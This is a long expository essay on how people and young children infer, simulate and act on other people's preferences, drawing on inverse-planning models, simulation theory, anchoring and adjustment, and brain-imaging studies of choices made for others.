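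The formula gives the same answer. If the cookies were closer by 1 point, a cracker lover would take them half the time and a cookie lover 88 per cent of the time, so the second choice is evidence of a preference for cookies, but weaker evidence than the first choice gave for crackers. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.50 that the person prefers crackers ends at 0.61. If the cookies were closer by 2 points, the second choice would be weaker evidence still, and the observer would end at 0.68.

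In a companion experiment, children knew the preferences of two puppets and had to infer which one couldn't climb. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and the other liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. Children picked the puppet that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb. A puppet with no preference has no reason to climb, so its choice is little evidence of its ability, but a puppet that prefers crackers and still takes cookies probably has trouble climbing. Because both puppets had done the same thing, the children had to combine what each puppet wanted with what it did.

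Children also allow for a chooser's inexperience. Four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly identified it as the puppet that had never seen the fruits before. This matters when shopping for a housemate, because the housemate's first purchase of a new brand shows what she expected to like, which may differ from what she liked.

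Much younger children seem to do parts of this. If someone pulls three toy frogs in a row out of a box that holds mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer that she prefers frogs, but they don't if the box holds mostly frogs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues interpret this as reasoning about effort, since picking out rare frogs is harder than taking the first toys she touches.

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers time how long they look at an event, on the assumption that they look longer at what they didn't expect. Liu (2020), in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, summarises a set of such studies. Ten-month-olds watched a cartoon character jump a low barrier to reach a yellow figure but refuse to jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier for a blue figure but refused a high one. With no barriers in the way, the infants looked longer when the character then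 chose the yellow figure, as if they had expected it to choose the blue one, which it had worked harder to reach. The result was the same when slopes or gaps replaced the barriers, so the infants weren't simply tracking height, distance or speed.

### Broccoli and crackers

In all these studies the child has no particular stake in what the puppet likes. Buying liquorice for someone when you dislike it yourself is harder, because you have to act on a preference that conflicts with your own. In the classic experiment on this, *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months, using Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli. They expected nearly all the children to prefer the crackers.

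Each child had 45 seconds to taste both foods. The experimenter then tasted them herself and acted delighted by one and disgusted by the other. She avoided words like "yummy" in case some children knew them and others didn't. Then she held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Neither her gaze nor her gesture showed which food she meant.

For half the children her tastes matched theirs, and for the other half she loved the broccoli. Both versions are needed because a child who only wanted to keep the crackers would also hand over broccoli, and would pass the mismatched version for the wrong reason. That child would fail the matched version, where she wanted the crackers.

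| What the child does | She likes crackers | She likes broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the food the child likes | Right | Wrong |
| Gets rid of the food the child dislikes | Wrong | Right |
| Gives the food she liked | Right | Right |

The 14-month-olds gave her whichever food they preferred themselves, while the 18-month-olds gave her the one she had liked, even when it was the broccoli. *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan and Denison, 2015) reports a training study based on the same task, which examined the shift between the two ages.

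The older children managed a small version of the liquorice errand, acting on a preference they didn't share, but it is less clear that they had anything like a utility function in mind. A child could do as well with the rule "give people what they smiled at", which doesn't require considering costs or comparing how much the woman liked each food. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) report that some researchers also doubt that children under four understand desires as subjective, and think they have only a sophisticated notion of what is objectively desirable. Such a child might see broccoli as the right thing for this woman to get, without understanding that two people can want incompatible things and neither be mistaken.

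To test whether young children understand desires as belonging to particular people, Proft (2021) combined incompatible desires with competitive situations, and compared what three-year-olds said about people's desires with what they said about false beliefs. The children did better with desires in both kinds of task, which suggests that they have this understanding. But in the competition task they had trouble actively choosing the option that was more desired. Saying what someone wants and choosing accordingly may develop separately.

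### One person's rewards inside another's

So far the person under observation has wanted things only for herself. The man on his errand is more complicated to explain, because what he wants depends on what she wants. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to cases like his by putting one agent's reward inside another's:

helper's reward = ρ × (expected reward of the other) − cost of the helper's action

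This is the sum from the liquorice example with ρ in place of w. A hinderer, like the housemate with a grudge, has a negative ρ.

To judge whether A is helping B, an observer has to work out B's goal at the same time, since pushing B towards a flower is helpful only if B wants the flower. Ullman and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 20 adults short films of a large and a small figure in a maze. The maze contained a flower and a tree, and in half of the 24 scenarios also a boulder that only the large figure could move. They stopped each film at several points, for a total of 96 clips, and asked whether the large figure was after the flower, after the tree, or trying to help or hinder the small one.

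They compared the answers with the inverse-planning model and with a rival that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures and how far each had just moved. Overall the two models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77. The cue model was slightly better at identifying when the large figure wanted the flower or the tree, but it was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, where its correlation with people's judgements was 0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning. One would expect this if helping has no characteristic look. Pushing someone, clearing a boulder and stepping aside can each help or hinder.

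The comparison gave the cue model an advantage, because Ullman and colleagues had fitted it to the participants' judgements. When they fitted it only to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation dropped to 0.42.

Inverse planning also made mistakes. In one film, the large figure pushed the small one once towards the flower and then wandered off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way because the small figure was already almost there and the push hardly seemed worth the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people help others towards goals they will probably never reach. The model can't explain this because its helper cares only about rewards the other has some chance of getting.

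Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, test the model more stringently by running it in reverse, since a good fit to people's judgements could be a coincidence of the chosen films. They had a computer search for animations that would lead an inverse planner to infer that, for example, a robot was helping a cube of cheese. When both characters just pursued their goals as well as possible, the result was often unclear, because a helpful robot has nothing to do once the cheese has arrived. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between two characters correctly when the computer had designed the animation with the observer in mind. The model can therefore be used to influence what people infer, as well as to match their judgements afterwards.

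Real helpers usually also want something for themselves and are unsure what the other person likes. *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) adds both to the model, which is again the man's weighted sum but with a weight on the chooser's own reward too. In the experiments, one person takes first pick from a shared supply of snacks and another gets what remains, so leaving the doughnuts is considerate only if the first person thinks the second likes them. In some experiments participants knew what the first person believed about the second's tastes and judged how much he cared about her. In another they knew how much he cared and judged what he believed. The model matched both kinds of judgement, and simpler models that ignored his beliefs did not explain them.

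Davis and colleagues had to change their original model. Suppose the person leaving snacks knows nothing about the recipient's tastes, so any snack has an expected value to her of 4. Two doughnuts are then worth 8, and so are a doughnut and a cupcake, but people consider it more thoughtful to leave one of each. The model matches that judgment if the second doughnut is worth less than the first. If it is worth half as much, two doughnuts are worth 6 and the mixed pair is worth 8. This assumption is reasonable for snacks, but they added it because the original model disagreed with what people were already known to think, so the revised model's agreement with that judgment isn't independent support.

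Even two-year-olds take into account how hard it would be for someone to help. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a study in which one puppet could work a musical toy on the first try and another needed several attempts. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer. The woman can reason the same way if she asks the man to fetch her liquorice, which would gain her 7.6 points, and he refuses. If she starts out thinking it equally likely that his weight for her is 0.5 or 0, her probability that he cares falls to 0.07 if he would have lost 1 point by going, but only to 0.36 if he would have lost 4.

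### Adopting someone's goals, and sharing their food

People want to know who is attached to whom, but a single favour can have many motives. In *Adopted Utility Calculus* (2022), the psychologist Lindsey Powell proposes that infants' first idea of a social bond is that one individual consistently takes on another's goals and needs. On this proposal, if a man fetches liquorice for a woman one day and mends her bicycle the next, an observer concludes that her utility has become a lasting part of his, and expects him to keep helping her.

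Powell argues that this one idea can account for findings on how infants think about helpers, fair individuals, social groups and people who imitate each other. She thinks these findings can be explained without the built-in moral sense, or built-in preference for those similar to themselves, that other researchers have credited infants with. Imitation is an informative case because adoption runs in one direction. If A copies B, A has adopted B's goal, but we can't infer what B thinks of A. In the experiments in Powell and Spelke's *Preferences for Imitators in Preverbal Infants* (2018), infants gave no sign of expecting characters to approach those who had imitated them. This is consistent with Powell's proposal, although such a null result is weak support.

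A bond can also affect what people do without either person's valuing the other's welfare more. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat a relationship as part of the setting, like a wall or a steep hill. Colleagues may be strongly invested in each other's success and still not want to bite into the same burrito. Chen and colleagues therefore split the cost of a joint action into physical effort and social discomfort, with

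discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

where risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, I is how intimate they are, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort.

Suppose two people can share a burrito by both biting from it, at a risk of 2, or by fetching a knife, at an effort of 1. With γ = 1, the discomfort of sharing bites is 0.2 for close friends (I = 0.9) and 1.8 for colleagues (I = 0.1), so friends will usually bite and colleagues will usually fetch the knife. Under the same choice rule as before, an observer who initially thinks the two relationships equally likely and then sees the pair bite assigns a probability of 0.69 to their being close friends. But if the nearest knife is far away and fetching it takes an effort of 4, colleagues would probably bite too, and seeing the pair bite raises that probability only to 0.52.

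Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments in which a total of 1,554 participants read stories about everyday situations. The researchers used a language model to list what the people in each story might have done instead, and to score how satisfying, effortful and socially risky each option was. A separate probabilistic model, which drew the inferences, captured participants' conclusions about what the people wanted, what their surroundings were like and how close they were to each other.

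This gives the liquorice buyer another possible explanation for a refusal. If a new housemate turns down a piece from his half-eaten packet, she may dislike liquorice, or she may not yet know him well enough to eat from the same bag. He can judge her tastes better from what she buys for herself.

### Simpler rules, or one's own decision process

The main objection to this view is that people may reach the same answers in a simpler way, without an explicit model of the other's preferences. This objection applies to much of the infant evidence. In well-known experiments, infants reach for a character who pushed another up a hill rather than one who got in its way. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, notes that the helped character often showed pleasure only in the helping scenes, and that helpers also tended to imitate or move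 in time with the character they helped. Infants might prefer characters who join in with others, without understanding anyone's goal.

Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, tested the utility account more directly. Their 12-month-olds watched a helper clear an obstacle so that another character could take a short path to a strawberry. In the test, the helper either cleared the obstacle in the way or moved one that was blocking nothing. If infants thought the helper was trying to save the other character effort, the pointless move should have surprised them and held their attention longer. They looked for 16 seconds at each, and the data favoured "no difference" by about nine to one. Another group, who had seen the same introduction, did look longer when the character going for the strawberry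 took a needless detour (17 seconds against 10). So infants understood what the character wanted, but apparently not that the helper was acting on that preference.

Three-year-olds did better in some respects. Asked which of two characters had helped, they picked the one who had shortened the path in 61 per cent of trials when the other had done something irrelevant, and in 64 per cent when the other had got in the way. Both figures were above chance, though the lower one only just. But when the children could help by moving one of two rocks, they didn't reliably move the one that opened the shorter path. They could recognise when someone had raised another's utility well before they could be relied on to maximise it. They may have understood the situation but taken "help" to mean making things better, which gave them no reason to look for the best way. The character couldn't have reached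 its apple without the child, so moving either rock was some help. Someone who wants to buy snacks well for another person does have to look for the best option.

*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* suggests instead that toddlers care about how hard the helped character's task was. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues reply that toddlers may only expect characters with harder tasks to fail without help, which they could do without thinking that the purpose of helping is to reduce effort.

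Simple rules do worse when an agent acts alone. Liu reports that she and her colleagues disabled parts of their inverse-planning model. One version measured cost by the length of the path, another measured value by how often the character had chosen something, and a third kept cost and reward but never combined them. Only the full model explained all the infant results. Together with the cue model's trouble with boulders, these results suggest that any set of rules able to match people across new situations would have to be long, and would start to look like a calculation of costs and rewards. They don't show that people carry out the calculation exactly, or that 12-month-olds extend it to helpers.

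Simulation, in which the man predicts her choice by running his own decision process with her tastes, is harder to rule out. Defenders of the explicit model can cite Liu's experiments with three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and grasp things. Without any training, the infants looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at a direct one, provided that the hand made the object light up on contact. So they had some understanding of an action they had never performed, which counts against the idea that infants can understand others only through their own movements. But it doesn't count against the man simulating her choice, because he has chosen between snacks many times himself.

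The two theories also overlap more than their names suggest. To use Bayes' rule, the man needs the probability that a liquorice lover would have bought liquorice. Chandra and colleagues write that an observer can estimate this by imagining how the agent would plan. The man could do this with his own decision process, trying out "liquorice lover" and "chocolate lover" in turn, seeing what he would have bought as each, and keeping whichever fits what she did. He would then represent her tastes explicitly but use his own planning to work out what someone with those tastes would choose.

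## The view that people run their own decision process from the other's standpoint

According to simulation theory, people mostly predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place and noticing what they would choose. They don't need a theory of how minds turn wants into actions, because their own minds already do it.

### Borrowing one's own planner

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward the modern version of this view in 1986, as did Alvin Goldman in 1989. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain it with an analogy before arguing against it. An engineer who wants to know how a new aeroplane will fly can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model in a wind tunnel. Similarly, someone who wants to know what another person will do can work it out from a theory of how minds work or use their own mind as the model.

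Normally a man's beliefs and desires feed into his decision process, which sends its decision to whatever controls his movements. To simulate his housemate, he disconnects the process from those controls and gives it a pretend taste for liquorice and a pretend belief that the shop sells it. The process returns "buy liquorice", and he takes this as a prediction about her. Gordon describes this as running the process "off-line". The man may be aware only of the prediction.

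Because of the disconnection, he can work out that she would finish the whole bag without wanting to eat any himself. But he does act on the errand, so if the theory is right, he uses his decision process twice. He first runs it off-line with her tastes to find out what she would pick. He then runs it in the ordinary way, with that answer and his own reasons for pleasing her, to decide what to do.

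Someone who simulates another person's decision still needs a model of her utility function to supply the pretend preferences, so simulation replaces only a theory of how she turns preferences into choices. When she is choosing between two snacks and he knows how she rates them, the choice takes almost no planning, and it is hard to tell whether he is simulating her decision process or applying a theory of it. The two accounts differ more when that process is difficult or prone to quirks, as in weighing a gamble.

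Simulation is attractive mainly because it requires few additional mental resources. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) asks why a brain would build a general model of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. He makes the same point about inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed that approach around a theory of rational action, but they accept that an observer could use his own planning mechanism instead.

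Gordon also argues that when a person explains someone else, his brain leaves his own beliefs and preferences in place and corrects them when a prediction fails, much as video compression stores only what has changed since the last frame. Discarding them all would waste effort and information, while keeping them all would lead him to treat everyone else as a copy of himself. If there is a puddle in the path, the man takes it to be there for his housemate too, without forming a belief about her beliefs. Likewise, he would treat chocolate as the thing to buy until she showed some sign of disagreeing.

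The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares the founders' accounts, which differ in their details. For Goldman, the man first produces a simulated decision, then recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and finally attributes it explicitly to her. Gordon thinks the last two steps are usually unnecessary. The man imagines being her at the shelf, as an actor plays a part, and whatever he decides there already represents her decision. On Gordon's account, he starts with preferences that belong to nobody in particular and separates hers from his only where he has to.

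Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about bridges, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that he needs a theory of bridges because he doesn't work like a bridge, whereas he does work like other people. Frank Jackson answered that he must then be assuming that people are alike, which is a piece of theory. But the method could work because people are alike, even if the person using it has never thought about whether they are.

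### Choices that people fail to foresee

If a person's decision process has a quirk they don't know about, their simulation of someone else should still reproduce it, just as a model aeroplane will stall in a wind tunnel whether or not the engineer expects it to. A prediction from theory can include only the quirks that the theory covers. Stich and Nichols test for this difference by looking for odd behaviour that most people share and asking whether people predict it.

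In one of their examples, shoppers rated the quality of several identical garments. They strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Few people who imagine themselves in the shop predict this preference. In another example, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and the seller later tried to buy the tickets back. Workers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich described the situation to several large classes, and almost none of the students predicted the difference.

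Other psychologists who repeated the lottery study also got surprising results, so the chance to choose may not have been the only factor. But Nichols, Stich and colleagues ran a version, reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, in which the people with tickets did show the effect and others who knew every detail of the situation still failed to predict it.

A defender of simulation can reply that the inputs were at fault. Someone reading about a row of garments may lack information that a shopper standing in front of it has. If the description leaves out whatever draws shoppers to the right, even a perfect copy of the shopper's decision process would miss the effect. This reply is plausible, but it makes simulation harder to refute, because any failed prediction can be attributed to poor imagination.

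Stich and Nichols also cite experiments in which a child and another person both saw that a box held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then told the other person that she had moved one item from the box to a bag. Four-year-olds could make this kind of inference themselves, but most said that the other person didn't know what was in the bag. If they had put themselves in that person's place, they should have made the same inference and said that the person knew. Stich and Nichols conclude that the children hadn't yet learned that people can come to know things by inference. These experiments test how children attribute knowledge, and attributing tastes might work differently.

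Heal responded by narrowing the theory. She thinks people simulate only rational steps, where the content of one thought makes sense of the next. The man can use simulation to work out that a housemate who wants liquorice and believes the corner shop has it will go there. But if she has taken a tablet that spoils her appetite, he has to know what the tablet does, because imagining that he has swallowed it won't make him less hungry. The tendency to choose the right-hand garment isn't a rational step either, so on this view simulation was never supposed to predict it.

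Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call that restriction unprincipled. By then they had also come to think that "simulation" covers too many different processes for it to be useful to ask which side is right. They accept that some of these processes clearly exist, including what they call "actual-situation-simulation". Someone who predicts a classmate's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself seems to be an example, since he needs no pretend beliefs or desires. They find prediction driven by pretence controversial, and this includes an errand for someone with different tastes, where the man takes on tastes that he doesn't have.

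Most researchers now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. In some mixed accounts, including one that Nichols and Stich proposed in 2003, people rely mainly on a body of knowledge about minds and supplement it with simulation. In others, including Heal's and Goldman's later work, people rely mainly on simulation and use such knowledge to fill the gaps. According to the encyclopedia, the evidence hasn't settled how much each contributes.

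### Biasing people's own choices to see whether their predictions change

If people predict others' choices by running their own decision process, their predictions should show the biases of that process. But a correlation between what people like and what they think others like isn't enough to show this, because someone with an explicit model of another person may also start from his own tastes. People also take longer to predict a choice that would be hard for the other person, even if it would be easy for them. They may be working through the decision from the other person's standpoint, or they may be using an explicit model to compare two options with similar values.

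A better test is to change people's decision process and see whether their predictions change with it. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) did this in three preregistered online experiments, reported in *Deciding to simulate*. In every trial, participants chose between a sure gain of 15 or 25 points and a gamble that could yield more or nothing.

Participants first made 104 choices for themselves between a gamble and a sure gain. One group saw gambles with mostly high chances of paying out, which were usually worth taking, and the other saw mostly poor ones. Then both groups saw the same new set of choices, in which the gamble and the sure gain were about equally attractive on average. A middling gamble looks better to someone who has just seen many bad ones, so the group used to poor gambles should accept more of the new ones.

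In the control experiment, 266 people went on choosing for themselves. In Experiment 1, another 266 chose as they thought an "average, typical person" would. In Experiment 2, 199 people made 100 choices for each of two imaginary people. The risk-seeker bets a day's income on a sporting event, speeds, downloads films illegally and puts 5 per cent of his annual income into volatile stocks. The risk-averse person avoids such bets, keeps to the speed limit, streams films legally and puts the 5 per cent into a savings account. Half the participants chose for the risk-seeker first, and half chose for the risk-averse person first.

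The table shows how much more often the group used to poor gambles accepted the gamble in the second stage. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported t statistics and group sizes. The last column shows how closely participants' second-stage choices followed their own earlier willingness to gamble.

| Choosing as | Gap between groups | p | Correlation with own earlier choices (group used to good gambles; group used to poor ones) |
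|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.78; 0.70 |
| An average person | 0.45 | below 0.001 | 0.24; 0.29 |
| A risk-averse person | 0.59 | below 0.001 | 0.42; 0.29 |
| A risk-seeking person | 0.09 | 0.504 | 0.09; 0.01 |

The bias carried over to predictions for the average and the risk-averse person. Participants who had seen poor gambles predicted more gambling than the other group did, as their altered sense of a good gamble would lead them to. The result is hard to explain if participants used their own past choices as evidence about others, because this group had turned down most of the gambles they saw and so should have expected other people to be cautious too.

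The bias was weaker, though, in people's own choices than in their predictions. This is odd if predictions come from a copy of the decision process, because the copy shouldn't be more biased than the original. In the control experiment, the gap was clearest at the start and faded over the trials. Stuchlý and colleagues also fitted a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and a choice is made. The model separates how people value the options from any leaning they have before seeing them. After poor gambles, participants valued risky options more highly, but they also leaned towards the safe option, which they had been choosing all along. These two effects partly cancelled out when participants chose for themselves. The leaning carried over less to predictions, which may be why the bias was easier to see there.

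The bias might also have arisen before any simulation began. Stuchlý and colleagues suggest that the change in valuation may reflect how people perceive the size of the amounts on the screen. A participant who relied on a theory of what cautious people do would then give a biased answer without simulating anyone, because he would be applying the theory to distorted amounts. But the amounts would also be distorted when he predicted the risk-seeker's choices, and the bias disappeared in that case.

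### The risk-seeker

A p-value of 0.504 gives no good reason to think the groups differed, but it doesn't show that they were the same. The model's estimate of the difference in valuation runs from −0.34 to 0.33 for the risk-seeker and from 0.09 to 0.50 for the risk-averse person. The second range is centred on about 0.30, and the data on the risk-seeker don't rule out an effect of that size. However, the correlations are in line with the p-value. Participants' own willingness to gamble had almost no relation to what they predicted for the risk-seeker, and in both groups this relation was reliably weaker than for the risk-averse person.

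People seem to have weighed each gamble for the risk-seeker, as they did in their other predictions, but without the bias that affected those. Stuchlý and colleagues tested a model in which people accept a fixed share of gambles, such as four out of five for the risk-seeker, regardless of the details. It was not the best fit in any condition.

Perhaps people simulate only those who resemble them. The participants were more cautious than Stuchlý and colleagues had expected, so on average they were more like the risk-averse person. But if similarity were the whole explanation, the more cautious participants should have relied on themselves most when predicting that person, and an exploratory analysis gave little support for this. Alternatively, people may find it hard to imagine being someone who speeds and bets a day's pay on a match. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right because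 they didn't ask participants how similar to themselves they found each person, or how hard to predict.

A simulation theorist could reply that participants did simulate the risk-seeker, but replaced their own attitude to risk with an invented one, so their own attitude didn't bias their predictions. The test can't rule this out, because it detects simulation only when people's own attitudes affect their predictions. But the theorist would need to explain why participants replaced their attitude for the risk-seeker and not for the other person, when they had four sentences about each.

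The results count against the claim that people always predict others by running their own valuation of the options. They fit a mixed account, but almost any results would, unless the account specifies in advance whom people will simulate. They also bear on the process Stich and Nichols found controversial. Predicting an average person takes little pretence, since a participant can look at the gamble and ask whether it seems good. Predicting a very cautious person takes more pretence, and the bias still appeared. However, the participants were predicting fictional people from short descriptions and earned nothing for accuracy.

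### Hunger, thirst and unmet wishes

Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would bother the hikers more. People who had just exercised, and so were thirstier, were more likely to say thirst than people who were about to start. Participants' answers about the hikers followed what they said they would feel in the hikers' place, which suggests that they imagined themselves lost and assumed the hikers would feel the same.

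As with the gambles, people do this less for some targets than for others. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) had people read about a stranded hiker either outdoors in winter or indoors, or after eating salty snacks. Cold or thirsty readers thought the hiker would suffer more from the same discomfort, but only when the hiker shared their political views. A reader using a sensible theory of human bodies would know that conservatives and liberals get equally cold and thirsty, so the difference more likely reflects whose place readers put themselves in.

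Children's unmet wishes can interfere in a similar way. Atance and colleagues (2010) asked preschoolers to choose a gift for their mother, who would want something different from what they wanted. Three-year-olds did worse than four- and five-year-olds. But three-year-olds who had first received what they wanted chose a suitable gift more often than those who hadn't. Even a promise that they would receive it helped.

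A child who gives his mother a toy truck may believe she would like it, or he may know she wouldn't and choose it because he wants it himself. In the first case, his own wish has distorted his model of her. In the second, his model is sound, but he acts on his own wish instead. Having his wish met first would help him choose a better gift in either case. The children's explanations give some support to the first interpretation, since those who already had what they wanted referred more often to what their mothers wanted.

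It is unclear how much of this, if any, requires a theory of minds, given how male Eurasian jays feed their mates during courtship. Ostojić and colleagues (2013) let males watch a female eat her fill of one kind of larva, which makes her prefer another kind for a while. Given a choice, the males then fed her more of the kind she hadn't just eaten. They didn't do this when they hadn't seen her earlier meal, so they weren't simply reacting to how she behaved when they offered the food.

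In a 2014 follow-up, the same group also varied what the males had eaten. When both birds wanted the same food, the males shared it. When they wanted different foods, the males' choices shifted towards what they wanted themselves, but their own appetite didn't fully determine those choices. This resembles human projection, though a male could produce the same pattern by following a rule such as "bring her what she hasn't just had" while also tending to pick up the food he wants. There is also reason to be cautious about related findings in this species. In 2021, Amodio and colleagues ran five experiments, including replications, and found little evidence that jays hide food according to what a watching bird wants or can see. Those experiments were about hiding food from rivals, so they don't directly contradict the results on feeding a mate.

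### Starting from oneself and adjusting

Many of these errors fit a simple procedure that psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. A person starts from his own response and moves it towards what he knows about the other person, but often stops too early. If s is his own rating of something, t is the rating he would give for her if he adjusted fully, and k is the fraction of the distance he covers, his estimate is

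s + k(t − s)

Suppose the man starts from how much he likes each snack when he is hungry, 8 for chocolate and 1 for liquorice. A full adjustment would bring him to 3 and 7.6. If he adjusts only halfway, he estimates her ratings as 5.5 and 4.3, and he buys the wrong snack. To choose correctly, he has to make more than about 60 per cent of the full adjustment.

If he starts from his current lack of appetite instead of his tastes, he makes a different mistake. Both snacks are worth 0 to him now, so adjusting halfway towards her values gives estimates of 1.5 for chocolate and 3.8 for liquorice. He knows which snack she wants but underestimates how much she wants it. At w = 0.5, the trip scores 0.5 × 3.8 − 2 = −0.1, so he stays on the sofa, although he would have gone with the right estimate.

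Simulation theory can explain why people stop early. To run the process with her tastes, the man has to keep his own out of it, which takes effort. Epley and colleagues (2004) found signs of this when people judged how others would see things. Participants took longer to say that someone else's view would differ from theirs than to say it would be the same. Their judgments were also more self-centred under time pressure, and less so when they could earn money for accuracy.

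These results help to distinguish anchoring from the reasonable first guess of someone with an explicit model. Both start from the person's own preferences, but a first guess is revised in response to evidence, whereas moving away from an anchor takes effort. After watching his housemate buy liquorice twenty times, the man could say without hesitation what she likes, but anchoring could still bias him towards chocolate if he is tired or in a hurry.

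Anchoring alone doesn't explain the predictions for the risk-seeker. According to the formula, a bias in a person's own valuation carries over into their prediction, multiplied by 1 − k. If participants in Experiment 2 had adjusted by the same fraction for both imaginary people, both sets of predictions should have been equally biased. For the risk-seeker, they would have had to adjust almost completely or start from something other than their own valuation. Stuchlý and colleagues suggest that trial-by-trial models could show how people shift between their own preferences and someone else's.

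## Whether the brain values things for others with the same machinery

If simulation theory is right, a man choosing for his housemate should use the same parts of his brain as when he chooses for himself. That result wouldn't prove the theory, since he could also look up her preferences in an explicit model and then compare the options with the same mechanism he uses for his own choices. But brain scans can show whether his brain represents both his preferences and hers while he chooses, and whether it represents them separately.

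Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of nearby neurons. Researchers say an area tracks a value if its signal rises and falls with that value from one choice to the next. Tracking is a correlation, so it doesn't show that people need the area to choose.

### Two people's values in one scanner

To look for two people's preferences in one brain, researchers need choices for which they can put a number on both. They mostly use money that arrives sooner or later. A standard formula for the value of a delayed payment is

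V = M / (1 + KD)

where M is the amount, D the delay in days and K the person's discount rate. The table applies it to a patient person with K = 0.01 and an impatient one with K = 0.1, and shows how much more each values the option they prefer.

| Choice | Patient person | Impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| £10 today or £30 in 20 days | Prefers later, by 15 | Indifferent |
| £10 today or £15 in 50 days | Indifferent | Prefers sooner, by 7.5 |
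| £10 today or £20 in 30 days | Prefers later, by 5.4 | Prefers sooner, by 5 |

An area that tracks the patient person's value difference should respond most to the first choice and least to the second, and an area that tracks the impatient person's should do the opposite. If both people had the same discount rate, the columns would be identical and researchers could not tell the two sets of values apart with any scan.

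In *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) therefore looked for people whose preferences differed. They screened 87 volunteers online and paired the ten who had the highest discount rates with the ten who had the lowest. Each person learned the partner's preferences by guessing the partner's questionnaire answers and seeing whether each guess was right. The partners then met, and each took a turn in the scanner while the other watched from the operator's room.

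In the scanner, participants faced new choices in blocks of 40. In some blocks they chose for themselves, and in others they made delegated choices, picking what the partner would have picked. The researchers paid out one randomly selected choice of each kind, giving the participant the result of their own choice and the partner the result of the delegated one. To keep the two people's values as unrelated as possible, the researchers had searched through 10,000 simulated sets of choices for the best one. The correlation between the partners' value differences averaged −0.11. One participant couldn't reproduce the partner's choices, which left 19 for the analysis.

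### Executed and modelled values

The study concerned two neighbouring areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The lower one, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tends to track value when people choose for themselves. The upper one, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, tends to be active when they think about other people's intentions. The two areas might separate one's own values from other people's, or they might separate the values that govern the current choice from those that don't, which Nicolle and colleagues call "executed" and "modelled" values. Most experiments can't distinguish these hypotheses, because people carry out their own choices and only think about those of others. Delegated choice can, because people carry out a choice based on someone else's values.

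| Area and task | Values expected if areas divide by person | Values expected if areas divide by role |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral, choosing for oneself | Own | Own |
| Ventral, choosing for the partner | Own | Partner's |
| Dorsal, choosing for oneself | Partner's | Partner's |
| Dorsal, choosing for the partner | Partner's | Own |

Nicolle and colleagues measured the signal at five points from the bottom of this region to the top and calculated how steeply it changed. They found a strong gradient from executed to modelled values (t = 6.28, where t is the slope divided by its uncertainty, and values beyond about ±2.1 are significant with 19 people). They found no significant gradient from self to other (t = −1.06). A direct comparison showed that the first gradient was significantly stronger than the second (t = 6.18). The same pattern appeared in a second region, the temporoparietal cortex,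 further back on the side of the brain.

To check the swap, they located the ventral and dorsal areas using choices made for one person, then measured the signals there during choices made for the other, so that they couldn't get the result just by picking favourable spots. The ventral area tracked the values of whichever person's preferences governed the choice, and the dorsal area tracked the other person's.

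The dorsal result is the more surprising of the two. When people made choices about their own money, the dorsal signal followed their partner's discount rate, which was irrelevant to the decision. When they chose for the partner, it followed their own preferences instead. If snacks work like delayed money, the brain of a man who prefers chocolate but buys liquorice for his housemate may still be ranking the snacks by his own taste.

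Nicolle and colleagues mention that the dorsal signal during delegated choice could instead reflect the participant projecting his own values into the partner's mind. To work out what the partner wants, he might estimate how far those values would sway the partner. The experiment can't separate this from a simple record of what the participant himself would have liked.

### Pleasure in giving

Earlier studies had also found ventral activity when people did something for others, and researchers often took it as a sign that people find generosity rewarding. Nicolle and colleagues reject this explanation for their own data. If the ventral area automatically tracked how much the participant liked the options, its signal should have reflected his own discount rate whoever he was choosing for. But when he chose for his partner, the ventral signal reflected the partner's discount rate, while the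 dorsal signal reflected his own.

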